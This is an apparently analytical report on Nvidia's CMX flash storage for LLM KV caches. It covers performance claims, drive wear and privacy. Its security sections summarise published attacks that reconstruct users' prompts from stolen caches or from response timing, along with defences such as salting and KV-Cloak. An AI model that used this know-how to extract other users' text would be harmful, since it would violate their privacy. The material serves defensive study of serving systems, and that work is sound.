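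These are very different claims, because storage uses only a small part of a pod's power. Nvidia (2026) gives an operating power of 101 kilowatts for 32 Rubin GPUs in a November benchmark run. At that rate, a full pod of 1,152 GPUs would need about 3.6 megawatts. If an STX rack drew 100 kilowatts and a traditional store doing the same work drew 500, replacing the traditional store with the STX rack would reduce the total from 4.1 to 3.7 megawatts. If the GPUs produced as many tokens as before, each token would take about 10 per cent less energy.

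Nvidia's product page describes the benefit as power that a data centre can give to GPUs instead of storage, which fits this calculation. However, NAND Research's *Improving Inference with NVIDIA’s ‘CMX’ Inference Context Memory Storage Platform* notes that BlueField-4 itself uses power, and that GPUs use more when they have to recompute a cache that an unprotected store has lost.

A fivefold drop in energy per token for the whole pod would have to come mainly from the GPUs producing more. If the GPUs were spending 80 per cent of their time on recomputation, they were already drawing close to full power, so using that time for new tokens would cut the energy per token about fivefold. If they were waiting instead, the saving would be smaller, because an idle GPU draws less power. If idle GPUs draw half power, for example, average GPU power would rise from 60 to 100 per cent of the maximum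 as output rose fivefold, so each token would take a third of the energy it took before, not a fifth. The speed and power claims therefore overlap, and multiplying them to get a 25-fold gain would be a mistake.

The claim about cost also depends on speed. A system that is five times as fast gives at least five times the performance per dollar only if it costs no more than the old one. The June overview promises a lower cost per token but no longer gives a number.

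The other two March figures concern STX as a whole. The fourfold energy efficiency compares processors for high-performance storage, and the doubled ingestion rate refers to reading in company documents. Neither measures how fast a GPU retrieves its KV cache.

### The 80 per cent ceiling

If GPUs lose a share $f$ of their time to recomputing context and waiting for it, and CMX removes the whole loss without changing anything else, output rises by a factor of

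$$\frac{1}{1-f}.$$

If half the time is lost, removing that loss can at most double the speed. A fivefold gain is possible only if at least 80 per cent of the time is lost, and at 80 per cent CMX would have to remove the entire loss. If it removed nine-tenths of that loss, the system would run about 3.6 times as fast.

Whether GPUs lose that much depends on how long the old system kept its caches. The DeepSeek-V3 example from the previous section can be used to estimate the loss roughly. The GPU in that example needs 4.4 seconds to recompute the median coding-agent history of 119,000 tokens, but only 0.06 seconds to process the 875 new tokens. If it generates 1,500 tokens per second across all its users, the 214-token answer takes another 0.14 seconds of GPU time. Each run then takes 0.2 seconds of useful work, plus any time spent rebuilding lost history.

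The next table combines this with the hit rates that Zhu and colleagues calculated for different storage times. About 0.8 per cent of the input is new text that no cache can supply, so the table counts only the remaining misses as lost history.

| Old system keeps caches for | History recomputed | GPU time lost per run | Share of time lost | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no time at all | 100% | 4.4 s | 96% | 23x |
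| 1 minute | 13.8% | 0.61 s | 75% | 4.1x |
| 5 minutes | 5.0% | 0.22 s | 52% | 2.1x |
| 1 hour | 0.6% | 0.03 s | 12% | 1.1x |

A fivefold gain is therefore modest compared with a system that discards everything between runs, but avoiding recomputation can't produce that gain over a system that already keeps caches for an hour. Losing even a small share of histories matters because recomputing a single long one takes more than twenty times as much GPU time as the useful part of a run. For a fivefold gain, about 18 per cent of runs on the existing system would have to lose their entire history.

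The gains would be smaller for a model whose attention needs less computation. If attention took no time, recomputing the history would take 0.9 seconds, and the largest gain over a five-minute cache would be a factor of about 1.3.

Sharing caches between servers could also account for a large gain. Arya and colleagues estimate that in Microsoft's busiest hour, it would cut the proportion of calls that must recompute their context from 20.2 to 5.4 per cent. If those contexts were as long as the one in the example, sharing would raise output about 2.5 times, even compared with deployments that each had unlimited memory of their own.

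Waiting for slow storage can waste just as much GPU time. Given enough requests, a new system could easily achieve a fivefold gain over one like Ibrahim's overloaded server, whose GPUs were only 7 per cent busy. But recomputing the same prompts also solved that server's problem, so beating badly run storage isn't enough to show that a new storage tier is worthwhile.

### How larger batches could raise the ceiling

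CMX could exceed the ceiling if it also made the useful work faster. During decode, a GPU reads the model's weights once per step for all the requests in its batch, the group it is processing together. If paused sessions no longer take up GPU memory, more active ones fit into the batch, and each reading of the weights produces more tokens. If the useful work becomes $g$ times as fast, the maximum gain is

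$$\frac{g}{1-f}.$$

With $g=2$, a loss of 60 per cent would be enough for a fivefold gain.

In the earlier example, eight Rubin GPUs running GLM-5.2 had room for 136 active sessions, but only 22 if they kept the caches of paused sessions for an hour. Each decode step reads 753 GB of weights, plus about 0.8 GB of selected cache and indexer data per active session. Together, the GPUs can read 153.6 TB per second.

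| Active sessions | Data read per step | Time per step | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 771 GB | 5.0 ms | 4,400 |
| 136 | 865 GB | 5.6 ms | 24,000 |

Moving the paused caches elsewhere would raise the maximum output by a factor of 5.5, even if it avoided no recomputation. This estimate is too high, because GLM-5.2 uses only some of its weights for each token and the smaller batch wouldn't need to read all of them. It also assumes that enough users are waiting to fill the larger batch.

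Host memory can provide much of this gain without CMX. With 136 active sessions, keeping paused caches for an hour would take 7.8 terabytes. The four Vera CPUs that accompany eight Rubin GPUs support up to 6 terabytes of memory, enough for about three-quarters of that. Keeping paused caches for only five minutes would take about 2.9 terabytes, so they would all fit. A fair test of CMX would compare it with a server that already uses its host memory well.

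### Tests of similar systems

Red Hat's test in November 2026 produced numbers close to Nvidia's. It used H100 GPUs, which are two generations older than Rubin, and Red Hat's own software for offloading KV cache from GPU memory. Singh reports 5.8 times the throughput and a drop in the time to first token from 60 seconds to 10, and attributes both to offloading, so the baseline was presumably the same system without it. Neither figure separates the contribution of host memory from that of slower storage.

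The two gains may well be the same improvement measured twice. If a fixed number of users send requests to an overloaded server, the time each request takes is inversely proportional to throughput. Raising throughput 5.8 times would cut a 60-second wait to 10.3 seconds, almost exactly what Singh reports. By the ceiling formula, the old system would have lost 83 per cent of its time, unless the new one also ran larger batches.

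A partner test from June found a smaller gain, roughly twofold. VAST Data (2026) and the software company Lablup ran a coding agent through many long tasks on a server with eight H100 GPUs and vLLM. Compared with keeping the KV cache in GPU memory alone, adding VAST's shared storage nearly halved the total running time and more than halved the average time to first token. The companies describe this workload as the one that GPU-only caching handles worst, so the test favoured shared storage.

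VAST Data has reported much larger gains with AMD's MI355X GPU. In its *Beyond HBM Limits*, remote storage made the first token arrive 9 times sooner and raised total throughput 9.7 times for many agents at once, compared with recomputing the context at the start of every turn. The open-source program LMCache managed the cache, and the data travelled by RDMA over an 800-gigabit network using NFS, an ordinary file-sharing protocol. On its community site, VAST Data summarises the same article with gains of 5.8 and 6.2 times, presumably from a different version of the test.

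Even the lower figures exceed the fivefold gain Nvidia claims, and they were achieved without a BlueField-4 enclosure or an Nvidia GPU. A fivefold gain over recomputation is therefore plausible for CMX, but it needn't be specific to CMX. If Nvidia's "traditional storage" were as fast as VAST's, it would provide most of the possible improvement without CMX.

Such results depend heavily on the speed of the GPU. Cloudian, which sells object storage, reports that each cache hit saved 158 seconds of GPU time with a context of 120,000 tokens, so the GPUs in that comparison must have processed fewer than 800 tokens per second. At the speed Ibrahim measured on eight B300 GPUs, the same context would take 2.3 seconds. A storage company that tests with slow GPUs can therefore report much larger savings than a customer with fast ones would get.

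Better software can also double throughput without any new storage. llm-d, the open-source cache project, tested a scheduler that sends requests to servers that already hold matching cache. The test used 16 H100s and the model Qwen3-32B, with groups of five prompts that shared 6,000 tokens of instructions. Compared with a standard Kubernetes service, which distributes requests without regard to the cache, throughput was up to 109 per cent higher and the time to first token was up to 99 per cent lower. Nvidia sells CMX together with Dynamo, whose router does the same job. If CMX with Dynamo were compared with older storage without it, the difference would include the router's effect as well as the hardware's.

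Google Cloud designed a test that separates the tiers more clearly, using workloads that fill GPU memory, host memory and local SSDs, with contexts from 1,000 to 100,000 tokens. The same approach would work for CMX, with its flash enclosures as another tier and an ordinary shared store on the same network as the baseline.

### Measurements of the storage chip

Nvidia has published measurements of the Vera CPU in the enclosures' BlueField-4 chips. In its storage benchmarks, Nvidia compares Vera with an x86 processor.

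| Task | Vera's speed relative to x86, at most |
|---|---|
| CRC checks | 3.67x |
| Compression | 3.29x |
| Rebuilding lost data | 3.26x |
| Compression followed by encryption | 3.21x |
| Decompression | 1.72x |
| Encryption | 1.43x |
| Decryption | 1.29x |

The tests ran entirely on data already in memory and involved no drives or network. Nvidia acknowledges that it still needs end-to-end tests to determine the effect on a complete storage system or on GPUs.

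The results have limited relevance to CMX. CMX doesn't need to rebuild lost data, and BlueField-4 has dedicated circuits for encryption and CRC checks, so the CPU may do little of the measured work when a GPU loads its cache. The results also don't confirm the fourfold energy efficiency of STX, since they measure speed. Nvidia says Vera also does more work per watt in selected tests, but the processor accounts for only part of a storage system's power use.

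### Why the 30-fold AgentX result is not a CMX result

In August, Nvidia reported a much larger gain for the whole Vera Rubin system. Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, writes that a Vera Rubin NVL72 rack produced up to 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as the previous generation's GB300 NVL72. Nvidia measured this with SemiAnalysis' AgentX benchmark and the model DeepSeek V4 Pro. SemiAnalysis had not yet tested Rubin. When Quilici and colleagues launched the benchmark the same day, their hardware list went up to the GB300, with Rubin due later that month.

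The comparison changes the GPU, the CPU and the links between them. Rubin's memory alone is twice as fast as the GB300's. Koparkar also lists several software techniques behind the results, including 4-bit weights, separate GPUs for prefill and decode, programs that fuse many operations, and moving KV cache to host memory and storage, but gives no separate figure for moving the cache. To isolate the effect of CMX, Nvidia would have to run the same sessions on the same Rubin rack with and without the flash enclosures.

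CMX was probably not in the test, though Nvidia's description doesn't rule it out. The tested system was the NVL72, whereas CMX sits in a separate STX rack. In a more detailed post on the result, Nvidia says the Vera CPUs handle KV cache offloading, which suggests the cache was moved to host memory. That post mentions BlueField-4 only as one of the parts that move data around the wider data centre. Koparkar's post likewise discusses BlueField-4 as part of the full platform, separately from the NVL72 results.

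The connection between CMX and the 30-fold figure comes from a November post by Nvidia about five ways to make better use of memory, including CMX. The claim that the five together "enable" the 30-fold gain appears in a summary at the top, which was written by a language model and which Nvidia warns may be incomplete. Nvidia is more cautious in the introduction, where it argues that memory capacity alone can't explain the gain, since both GPUs have 288 GB, and then presents the five techniques.

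Sources also report the figure differently. Koparkar gives up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt and a cost per token up to 35 times lower, while Elmeleegy describes the AgentX result as up to 30 times the throughput per dollar. The per-megawatt figure applies when each user receives 160 tokens per second. StorageReview reports that the workload had 140,000 tokens of context and that Rubin's advantage grows as the required speed per user rises. An operator whose users accept slower answers should expect a smaller gain.

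Rubin's results in MLPerf Endpoints, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, illustrate this. Nvidia ran Kimi K3 on both generations with a minimum of 50 tokens per second per user.

| | Vera Rubin NVL72 | GB300 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 32 | 48 |
| Simultaneous requests | 1,024 | 48 |
| Tokens per second | 41,414 | 2,210 |
| Power | 100.9 kW | 60 kW |
| Tokens per second per kilowatt | 410 | 37 |

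Rubin's advantage here is about 11-fold. Each Rubin GPU handled 32 requests at a time and each GB300 only one, although the two have the same amount of memory. Nvidia's footnote lists the number of GPUs, requests, speeds and power, but no storage tier, so this result can't be credited to CMX either.

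## What can go wrong when context is shared on flash?

Keeping context on flash creates two problems that speed tests don't measure. Saving the context gradually wears out the drives. A saved cache can also reveal what a user wrote to someone who gets hold of it or, in some cases, to someone who only measures how quickly the server answers.

### Why flash wears out

A flash cell stores data as electric charge behind a thin insulating layer. Each write or erase forces charge through that layer and damages it slightly, and eventually the cell can no longer hold its charge reliably. Reading does very little damage, so a drive's life depends mainly on how much the system writes to it.

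Drive makers express the limit in drive writes per day (DWPD), the number of times a customer can overwrite the whole drive every day during the warranty period. A 15.36-terabyte drive rated for one drive write per day over five years can take 1,825 full overwrites, or about 28,000 terabytes of writes.

The drive also does some writing of its own. It can only erase flash in large sections, and a section full of deleted data usually contains some data that is still needed. The drive has to copy that data elsewhere before it erases the section. Write amplification is the amount the drive writes to its cells divided by the amount the computer sent. Irawan and colleagues include it in their estimate of a drive's life, which in days is

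$$L=\frac{C\times N}{A\times W}.$$

$C$ is the drive's capacity, $N$ the rated number of full overwrites, $A$ the write amplification and $W$ the amount of data the system writes per day. The estimate is conservative because drive makers already allow for some amplification in their ratings.

At the 16 terabytes per GPU that Huang promised, CMX would have roughly one 15.36-terabyte drive for each GPU. In the earlier DeepSeek-V3 example, a GPU does 0.2 seconds of useful work for each run of a coding agent, which adds 1,089 tokens of new input and output. A GPU that did this around the clock would produce 5,445 tokens per second, or 33.1 terabytes of cache per day. If all of it went to flash once, without amplification, the drive would last

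$$L=\frac{15.36\times1{,}825}{1\times33.1}\approx847\text{ days,}$$

or 2.3 years.

| Drive rating | Life without amplification | Life if the drive writes everything twice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 DWPD | 2.3 years | 1.2 years |
| 3 DWPD | 7.0 years | 3.5 years |

A pod with only one STX rack has one drive for every three GPUs, so drives of this size rated at 1 DWPD would reach their write limit in about nine months.

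Real pods should write less than this, because GPUs are not busy all the time and many blocks never need to leave host memory. If only a third of the new cache reached flash, the drive in the example would last seven years. When a drive wears out, the GPUs can recompute the data it held, but the operator still has to buy a replacement. Drives installed together tend to wear out at about the same time.

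### How Gandalf reduces the wear

Irawan and colleagues estimate that the cache from coding agents would wear out a drive in 0.2 to 0.4 years, compared with a five-year warranty. Their figures imply a drive that can endure about 13,000 terabytes of writes, such as a 7-terabyte model rated at one drive write per day (DWPD).

Gandalf is designed for hybrid models such as Kimi K3. When a conversation continues, such a model needs its standard cache for the entire text but only the latest snapshot from its linear-attention layers. Gandalf therefore keeps snapshots in host memory and the standard cache on flash where possible.

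A strict division would waste space whenever one of the two was full and the other wasn't, so Gandalf decides case by case. New cache always goes to host memory first. When that is full, Gandalf moves a piece of cache to flash only if

$$H\,v\,C_r>\alpha\,(C_w\,s+R),$$

and otherwise drops it. The left side is the expected cost of dropping it. $H$ is the chance that a request will need it again, which Gandalf estimates from how many past sessions resumed after an equally long pause. $v$ is the number of chunks the GPU would have to recompute, and $C_r$ is the cost of each.

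The right side is the cost of keeping the cache. Writing $s$ bytes costs $C_w$ per byte, which is the drive's price divided by the total bytes that can be written to it over its lifetime. $R$ is the value of any older cache that the drive must delete to make room. The full rule also includes how long the cache has been idle and how much host memory it occupies. The operator chooses $\alpha$, and a higher value means fewer writes and more cache misses.

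#### The tests

Irawan and colleagues ran vLLM with the cache manager LMCache on recorded Claude Code sessions and logged the drive's reads and writes. They then replayed the log on an emulated SSD and used the result to check a simpler simulator, which let them test many policies without destroying real drives.

The main tests simulated Kimi K3 with 100 GB of host memory and a 1-terabyte drive rated at 1 DWPD for five years. Irawan and colleagues compared Gandalf with six other policies on the Claude Code sessions, requests from Alibaba's cloud and synthetic 100-turn conversations. The next table compares Gandalf with the simplest policy, which moves the least recently used data from host memory to flash.

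| Traffic | Gandalf's $\alpha$ | Drive life, simple policy | Drive life, Gandalf | Misses, simple policy | Misses, Gandalf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 0 | 4 months | about 13 months | 4.7% | 5.2% |
| Claude Code | 1 | 4 months | 17 months | 4.7% | 5.6% |
| Alibaba | 0 | 3.5 days | 5 days | 69.7% | 60.3% |
| Alibaba | 1 | 3.5 days | 253 days | 69.7% | 81.8% |

For coding agents, Gandalf makes the drive last about four times as long and adds few misses. On the Alibaba traffic, the drive lasts 73 times as long at $\alpha=1$, but largely because Gandalf wrote only 25 snapshots to flash, compared with about 90,000 under the simple policy. If a conversation's snapshot is missing, the system must reprocess the conversation from the beginning, even if its standard cache is still on the drive.

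The headline result is a drive life 7.3 times as long "on average", which is hard to reconcile with the detailed results. With $\alpha=0$, the setting that gives Gandalf the fewest misses, the drive lasted longer than under the competing policy with the fewest misses: 2 times as long on the Alibaba traffic, 3.3 times on Claude Code and 6.5 times on the synthetic conversations. In their conclusion, Irawan and colleagues give a range of 2 to 7.3 times, which fits these numbers better.

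They also calculated the cost of recomputation and drive wear per request. On the Claude Code traffic, wear made up 66 to 86 per cent of this cost under three of the other policies. Gandalf cost \$0.30 per thousand requests, compared with \$0.74 for the cheapest alternative. With Gandalf, requests waited slightly longer for their cache, averaging 0.78 seconds instead of 0.66.

The results also suggest a weakness in Nvidia's block manager, KVBM, which by default writes a block to flash only after a request has reused it. When Irawan and colleagues tested a similar rule with Qwen3.5-27B, misses rose from 10 to 14 per cent, and requests later read only 13 per cent of the snapshots written to flash. A snapshot is usually useful only once, so it is usually no longer needed by the time it qualifies for flash. Nvidia also calls KVBM a write-through cache in its guide, which means KVBM copies blocks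 before host memory is full, and some of those writes will be unnecessary.

#### Limits of the tests

The simulator assumes no write amplification, so real drives would probably wear out sooner under every policy. The tests also assumed small hardware. A Vera CPU supports 15 times as much host memory, and a larger drive can take proportionally more writes before wearing out. Gandalf manages one server's memory and drive, whereas CMX serves a whole pod.

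Estimates of the drive's life also depend on how much time the recordings cover. In one test with the Claude Code sessions, a competing policy wrote 153 terabytes and the drive lasted 59 days. For a drive that can take 1,825 terabytes of writes, this implies that the 153 terabytes were written over about five days. But Irawan and colleagues treat the same sessions as one day of traffic in their first estimate. If five days is right, the drive in that estimate would last up to two years instead of a few months.

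Gandalf also helps less with models that use one kind of attention throughout, such as DeepSeek-V3. A continuing conversation needs every part of such a model's cache again, so writing less to flash reduces cache hits nearly as much as it reduces wear.

### What drive makers offer

Kioxia announced the CM10, an SSD for CMX, in July 2026. *Kioxia launches KV caching SSD and AI-focussed fingernail drive* (Mellor, 2026) lists versions rated at 1 and 3 drive writes per day (DWPD), with capacities from 1.6 to 61.44 terabytes depending on the format. Makers usually reach the higher rating by reserving more of the flash as spare space, so the customer gets less usable capacity from the same chips. Micron and Samsung have announced drives of similar speed.

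The CM10 also supports Flexible Data Placement, which lets software label data that belongs together. If the blocks of one agent session share a section of flash and the system deletes them all at once, the drive can erase the section without copying anything first. This would bring write amplification close to 1, but only if the CMX software labels its blocks accordingly.

A KV cache is short-lived, so the flash that stores it doesn't need to keep data intact for months without power, as drives normally must. Flash that only has to hold data briefly can survive more writes. Irawan and colleagues mention a research system, FlashAccel, that uses this trade-off for KV caches. The approach may require changes to the drive itself.

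### Why a saved cache is as sensitive as the prompt

Each entry in a KV cache is a set of numbers derived from a particular token in the user's text. Anyone who has the cache and the model that produced it can recover the text. *Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao et al., 2025) demonstrates three ways to do this. The paper assumes an attacker who can read the stored cache and has the model's weights, such as a dishonest cloud provider.

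An attacker who steals a cache can try to recover the text behind it in three ways. The first is to reverse the calculation that produced the keys and values. This works best on the first layer of older models such as LLaMA-7B. Newer models compress their keys and values, so the calculation can't be uniquely reversed. The second is to run the same model on guessed text and look for matching entries, which works on any layer. The third is to load the stolen cache into the model and get the model to repeat the cached text. All three are easier with open-weight models because the weights are public.

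Connections between users and AI services are normally encrypted, but Luo and colleagues point out that the services' cache is almost always unencrypted, both in storage and when it moves between servers. Providers accept this because encrypting gigabytes of cache in software would slow down responses.

Information can also leak from the hardware. The survey *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes an attack that reconstructed users' input with an average cosine similarity of 98.7 per cent and the model's output with 98.0 per cent, without access to the model's weights or internal calculations. Cosine similarity measures how closely two texts resemble each other, not the percentage of words that are correct.

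### What timing can reveal

A customer may be able to learn about other customers' prompts without reading the cache. When a service shares cached text between customers, a request gets its first token sooner if it begins with text someone else has already sent. An attacker can therefore test guesses about what others have written by timing the responses.

*The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) demonstrated this with the SGLang engine. *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (Abu Bakar, 2026) summarises two other attacks, InputSnatch and PromptPeek.

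| Attack | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* | SGLang, recovery one token at a time, partly simulated | 91.5% of tokens recovered, with 97.9% accuracy |
| InputSnatch | medical questions | 62% of texts extracted exactly |
| InputSnatch | legal questions | 43–100% success, depending on the type of question |
| PromptPeek | up to 1,000 simultaneous users | worked steadily up to about 200 users, then recovered less text |

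*Governing the KV Cache* (2026) gives a 100 per cent success rate for all three attacks, which is higher than most of these results. The attacks also take many requests, about 119 per recovered token in the SGLang test, so limiting requests would slow an attacker.

Abu Bakar tested how well the timing signal survives on a busy server, using an 8-billion-parameter model on a small Nvidia GB10 machine that was also serving real users. With ordinary traffic, the chance that a cached request looked faster than an uncached one was 0.650 (0.5 is no better than guessing). It fell to 0.531 when extra requests overlapped with about 61 per cent of the measurement time, then rose slightly to 0.574 when the server was saturated. Abu Bakar does not regard heavy traffic as a defence, because an attacker can repeat the measurement.

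Timing attacks are easier when an attacker can predict most of the text, even if the software shares cache only in whole blocks. If a standard letter has one blank for a diagnosis, the attacker only has to try the likely diagnoses. Luo and colleagues consider timing attacks impractical against software that shares only whole blocks. A block in vLLM has 16 tokens by default, so an attacker who knew nothing about the text would have to choose among some $10^{80}$ possibilities, but real text is far more predictable.

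These attacks targeted caches in ordinary servers. PromptPeek recovered less text from busy servers because they ran out of memory and deleted caches sooner. With 16 terabytes per GPU, CMX could keep caches much longer and remove this accidental protection.

The timing signal would also depend on the length of the text. In the DeepSeek-V3 example, loading 2,000 tokens from CMX takes as long as recomputing them, so an attacker would learn almost nothing. For 119,000 tokens the difference is four seconds, which would be hard to hide even in heavy traffic. An attacker would have to submit the same long text to see this difference, so the attack would most likely reveal whether another customer has already processed a particular document.

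### What encryption protects

BlueField-4's encryption protects cache on the drives and on the network, for example if someone steals a drive. It doesn't reduce sharing as long as every GPU server can decrypt the same blocks. Dedicated circuits handle the encryption at the full speed of the link, so slowdown is less of a concern than it usually is with encryption.

Encryption does not stop timing attacks, because the system decrypts a matching block for any customer who is allowed to reuse it. It also can't protect against an operator who holds the keys. For customers who don't trust the operator, Nvidia offers confidential computing, which isolates data from the rest of the system while the chips process it. According to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), Nvidia's Dion Harris described the protected area as the CPU, the GPU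 and the NVLink connections between GPUs. That list includes neither BlueField-4 nor the flash enclosures. If the cache leaves the protected area before BlueField-4 encrypts it, the operator could in principle read it on the way.

Luo and colleagues propose a defence, KV-Cloak, which scrambles the cache with secret transformations that the model can undo. They report that it reduced the recovered text to random noise, with almost no loss of accuracy, and mostly added less than 1 per cent to the delay. Servers with the same secret can still share cache.

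### Separate caches for each customer

Timing attacks work because the identifier of a saved block depends only on the text, so any customer who sends the same text gets a match. An operator can prevent this by adding a salt, an extra value that becomes part of the identifier. According to *KV Cache System*, part of Nvidia's documentation for its TensorRT-LLM engine, requests can share blocks only if they have the same salt, which can be a user's or a company's ID. By default, all requests can share blocks, so an operator has to switch this protection on.

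Keeping each customer's context separate takes more extra storage and computation when customers have more text in common. Customers using the same coding agent share mainly its opening instructions. If 1,000 companies use an agent with a 20,000-token opening, GLM-5.2 needs 1.9 TB for separate copies instead of 1.9 GB for one. That is about a ten-thousandth of an 18.4 PB store. Each company's GPUs also have to prefill the opening once, which takes about a quarter of a second in the DeepSeek-V3 example. The much longer history of each session belongs to one customer, so it needs no extra copies.

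Keeping customers' caches separate adds more computation when many customers ask about the same public document, because the GPUs have to process it again for each one. A separate salt for every user would add even more, since colleagues working on the same code could no longer share its cache.

Several research systems try to keep some sharing. SafeKV, from *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025), isolates only the text it classifies as sensitive. Abu Bakar reports that this cut the extra time to first token from 50.4 to 11.7 per cent with a large Qwen model, and raised throughput by up to 2.66 times compared with fully separate caches. SafeKV stopped just over 94 per cent of attacks on average, so a customer with strict secrecy requirements may still prefer full separation.

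*Governing the KV Cache* proposes "boundary salting", which protects private text while still letting customers share some of the cache. Judging by the name, the salt applies only from the point where private text begins. For the coding agent, all customers could then share the 20,000-token opening but nothing after it. An attacker could still find out that someone uses the same agent, but that is rarely a secret.

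An operator could also delay answers so that cached and uncached requests take equally long. The GPUs would still do less work, but users would no longer get faster answers. *Where the Savings Go* (2026) examines the limits of hiding shared cache hits in this way and cites three other defences published in 2026: CachePrune, CacheSolidarity and PrivKV-Sched.

### Expiry and deletion

Deleting caches sooner gives attackers less time to find them, but it also causes more recomputation. Zhu and colleagues estimate that keeping caches for at most five minutes instead of an hour would lower coding agents' hit rate by about five percentage points. The shorter limit would also remove much of the reason to buy CMX, since host memory can often hold a cache for five minutes.

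The "retention" settings in Nvidia's software don't set a deadline for deletion. In TensorRT-LLM, an operator can give a block a priority from 0 to 100 for a set time. When the time is up, the priority returns to the default of 35, and the block stays until the system needs the space, which could be a very long time in a large store that is half empty. Dynamo accepts the cache-control settings that programs written for Anthropic's service may send, but Dhanani and Kosec explain that it doesn't use them to decide how long to keep a cache. The storage company Everpure warns that saved cache becomes an "unbounded liability" without expiry rules that work across all the servers sharing it.

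Deleting a block may not remove it from the drive immediately, because an SSD typically marks the space as free and erases it later. If the data is encrypted, the operator can make it unreadable sooner by destroying the key. Kioxia offers self-encrypting versions of its CM10 drive, but destroying the key for an entire drive makes every customer's cache on it unreadable. To delete only one customer's data this way, the operator needs a separate key for each customer, and customers with different keys can't share a copy of the same block.

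Nvidia has published little about how CMX handles any of this. Nvidia promises "secure, isolated access" to the store in its June overview and says in a post about BlueField that the storage processor "enforces tenant policy". Neither document explains who creates and holds the encryption keys, whether a key covers a drive, a customer or the whole pod, or whether the data is encrypted before it leaves the GPU server. Nvidia also gives no maximum storage time and does not explain how an operator can confirm that a customer's cache is gone.

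Nvidia's most detailed access controls may not apply to CMX. In a May 2026 post, Nvidia describes DOCA Vault, which runs on BlueField-4 and checks whether a program may open a particular file. Nvidia lists context memory among the things Vault protects, but it designed Vault for file-based storage, and DOCA Memos retrieves blocks by key. Vault might suit partner products that present the flash as files.

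A complete deletion would also have to cover every other tier that holds a copy, including GPU memory, the servers' own SSDs, and the ordinary shared storage where Nvidia would move long-inactive conversations. Replication and backups can leave several more copies in that shared storage.

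## Could other hardware, or models with smaller caches, do the same job?

Operators can save KV cache without CMX. They can keep it in the memory or SSDs of their GPU servers, in a shared memory pool, or on a storage system they already own, and open-source software can manage all of these. CMX is meant to offer far more capacity than host memory, but the extra capacity matters less if caches shrink. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model from September 2026, stores less than a hundredth as many bytes of KV cache per token as GLM-5.2.

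### Other places for the cache

| Place | Capacity | Bandwidth | Who can share it | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host memory | up to 1.5 TB per Vera CPU, or 750 GB per GPU | up to 1.2 TB/s per CPU | one server, unless software pools several | nothing extra, but memory is expensive |
| SSDs in the GPU server | 123 TB with eight 15.36 TB drives | about 80 GB/s with eight drives | one server, unless software pools several | drive slots and cache software |
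| CXL memory pool | 2 TB in a research system | 512 GB/s in total | up to eight servers on that system's switch | a CXL switch, memory devices and adapters |
| Existing storage over RDMA | up to petabytes | up to 100 GB/s on an 800-gigabit link | every server on the storage network | a fast network and storage software |
| CMX | 16 TB per GPU, according to Huang | 25 GB/s per GPU when all four in a server load | the whole pod | BlueField-4, Spectrum-X and an STX rack |

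The Vera CPUs in a pod can have at most 864 terabytes of memory between them. That is about a twentieth of the 18.4 petabytes Huang promised for CMX, and the CPUs need some of it for other work. But this memory is much faster than flash, so it makes sense to fill it before using flash of any kind.

Compute Express Link (CXL) is a standard that lets a processor read memory in another device with the same instructions it uses for its own. *Beluga* (2025), a paper on using CXL for KV cache, explains that version 2.0 of the standard introduced switches, which let several servers share one pool of memory. *SAC* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes the research system in the table. Reading scattered pieces of cache from that system's pool took 1.04 to 1.64 times as long as reading them from the server's own memory, while reading them over RDMA took 4 to 19.7 times as long.

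This short delay is useful for models with sparse attention. Ma and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.2 used only 21 per cent of a 128,000-token cache while it wrote a 1,000-token answer. SAC leaves the cache in the pool and fetches only the entries that the model selects. On a server with eight Nvidia H20 GPUs, it produced 2.1 times as many tokens per second as a system that loaded complete caches by RDMA, and the first token arrived 9.7 times sooner. It was only 9 per cent slower than a system that kept the caches in host memory.

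CMX would probably do better than the RDMA system in that comparison. Ma and colleagues measured RDMA loading times with a 100-gigabit network card, which has an eighth of BlueField-4's speed. Their 2-terabyte pool is also small, holding only about 217 requests with 128,000-token contexts at 9.2 GB each.

A larger pool would need many expensive memory chips. *A CXL Memory Rack for Multi-Turn LLM Serving* (2026) argues that their cost becomes significant once the reusable cache reaches tens or hundreds of terabytes. It proposes using CXL devices backed by SSDs instead. In one arrangement, the GPU servers would reach these devices by RDMA, which would make the design more like CMX but lose CXL's direct access.

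### LMCache and Mooncake

LMCache and Mooncake show that software can share saved context without BlueField-4. LMCache, the cache manager that Kang and colleagues tested, connects engines such as vLLM to whatever storage the operator has. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at the company Tensormesh, describe it in *LMCache*. For each request, LMCache checks which tokens are not yet in the store and copies their cache to host memory, a local disk or a remote one. When a later request begins with the same text, LMCache loads the cache back layer by layer while the GPU computes. The data can travel over ordinary Ethernet or by RDMA.

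Much of LMCache's speed comes from moving data in large pieces. Inference engines divide GPU memory into pages of about 20 to 63 kilobytes, which are too small to use a fast network well, so LMCache combines many pages into one transfer. Liu and colleagues cite a test between two AMD servers in which throughput rose from 4 GB per second with 64-kilobyte transfers to 30 GB per second with 1-megabyte transfers and 49 GB per second with 16-megabyte transfers. Nvidia's serving software, Dynamo, can also use LMCache, so an operator can choose Dynamo without buying Nvidia's storage hardware.

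Liu and colleagues also collected usage data from operators who agreed to share it. In one week, more than 19 per cent of these operators reused the average stored token over 1.5 times. By the earlier estimate, short contexts need about 1.6 reuses to justify the wear on a flash drive, so many operators would gain little by writing them to flash. Some applications also cut off the beginning of a long conversation. This changes the prefix and can halve the hit rate, which a larger or faster store wouldn't prevent.

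*Mooncake* (2024) describes a system that pools the spare CPUs, memory and SSDs of a GPU cluster into one store and moves cache between servers by RDMA. A central scheduler assigns each request to a server based on where the request's cache is and how busy the servers are. It also copies popular cache blocks to several servers so that none becomes a bottleneck.

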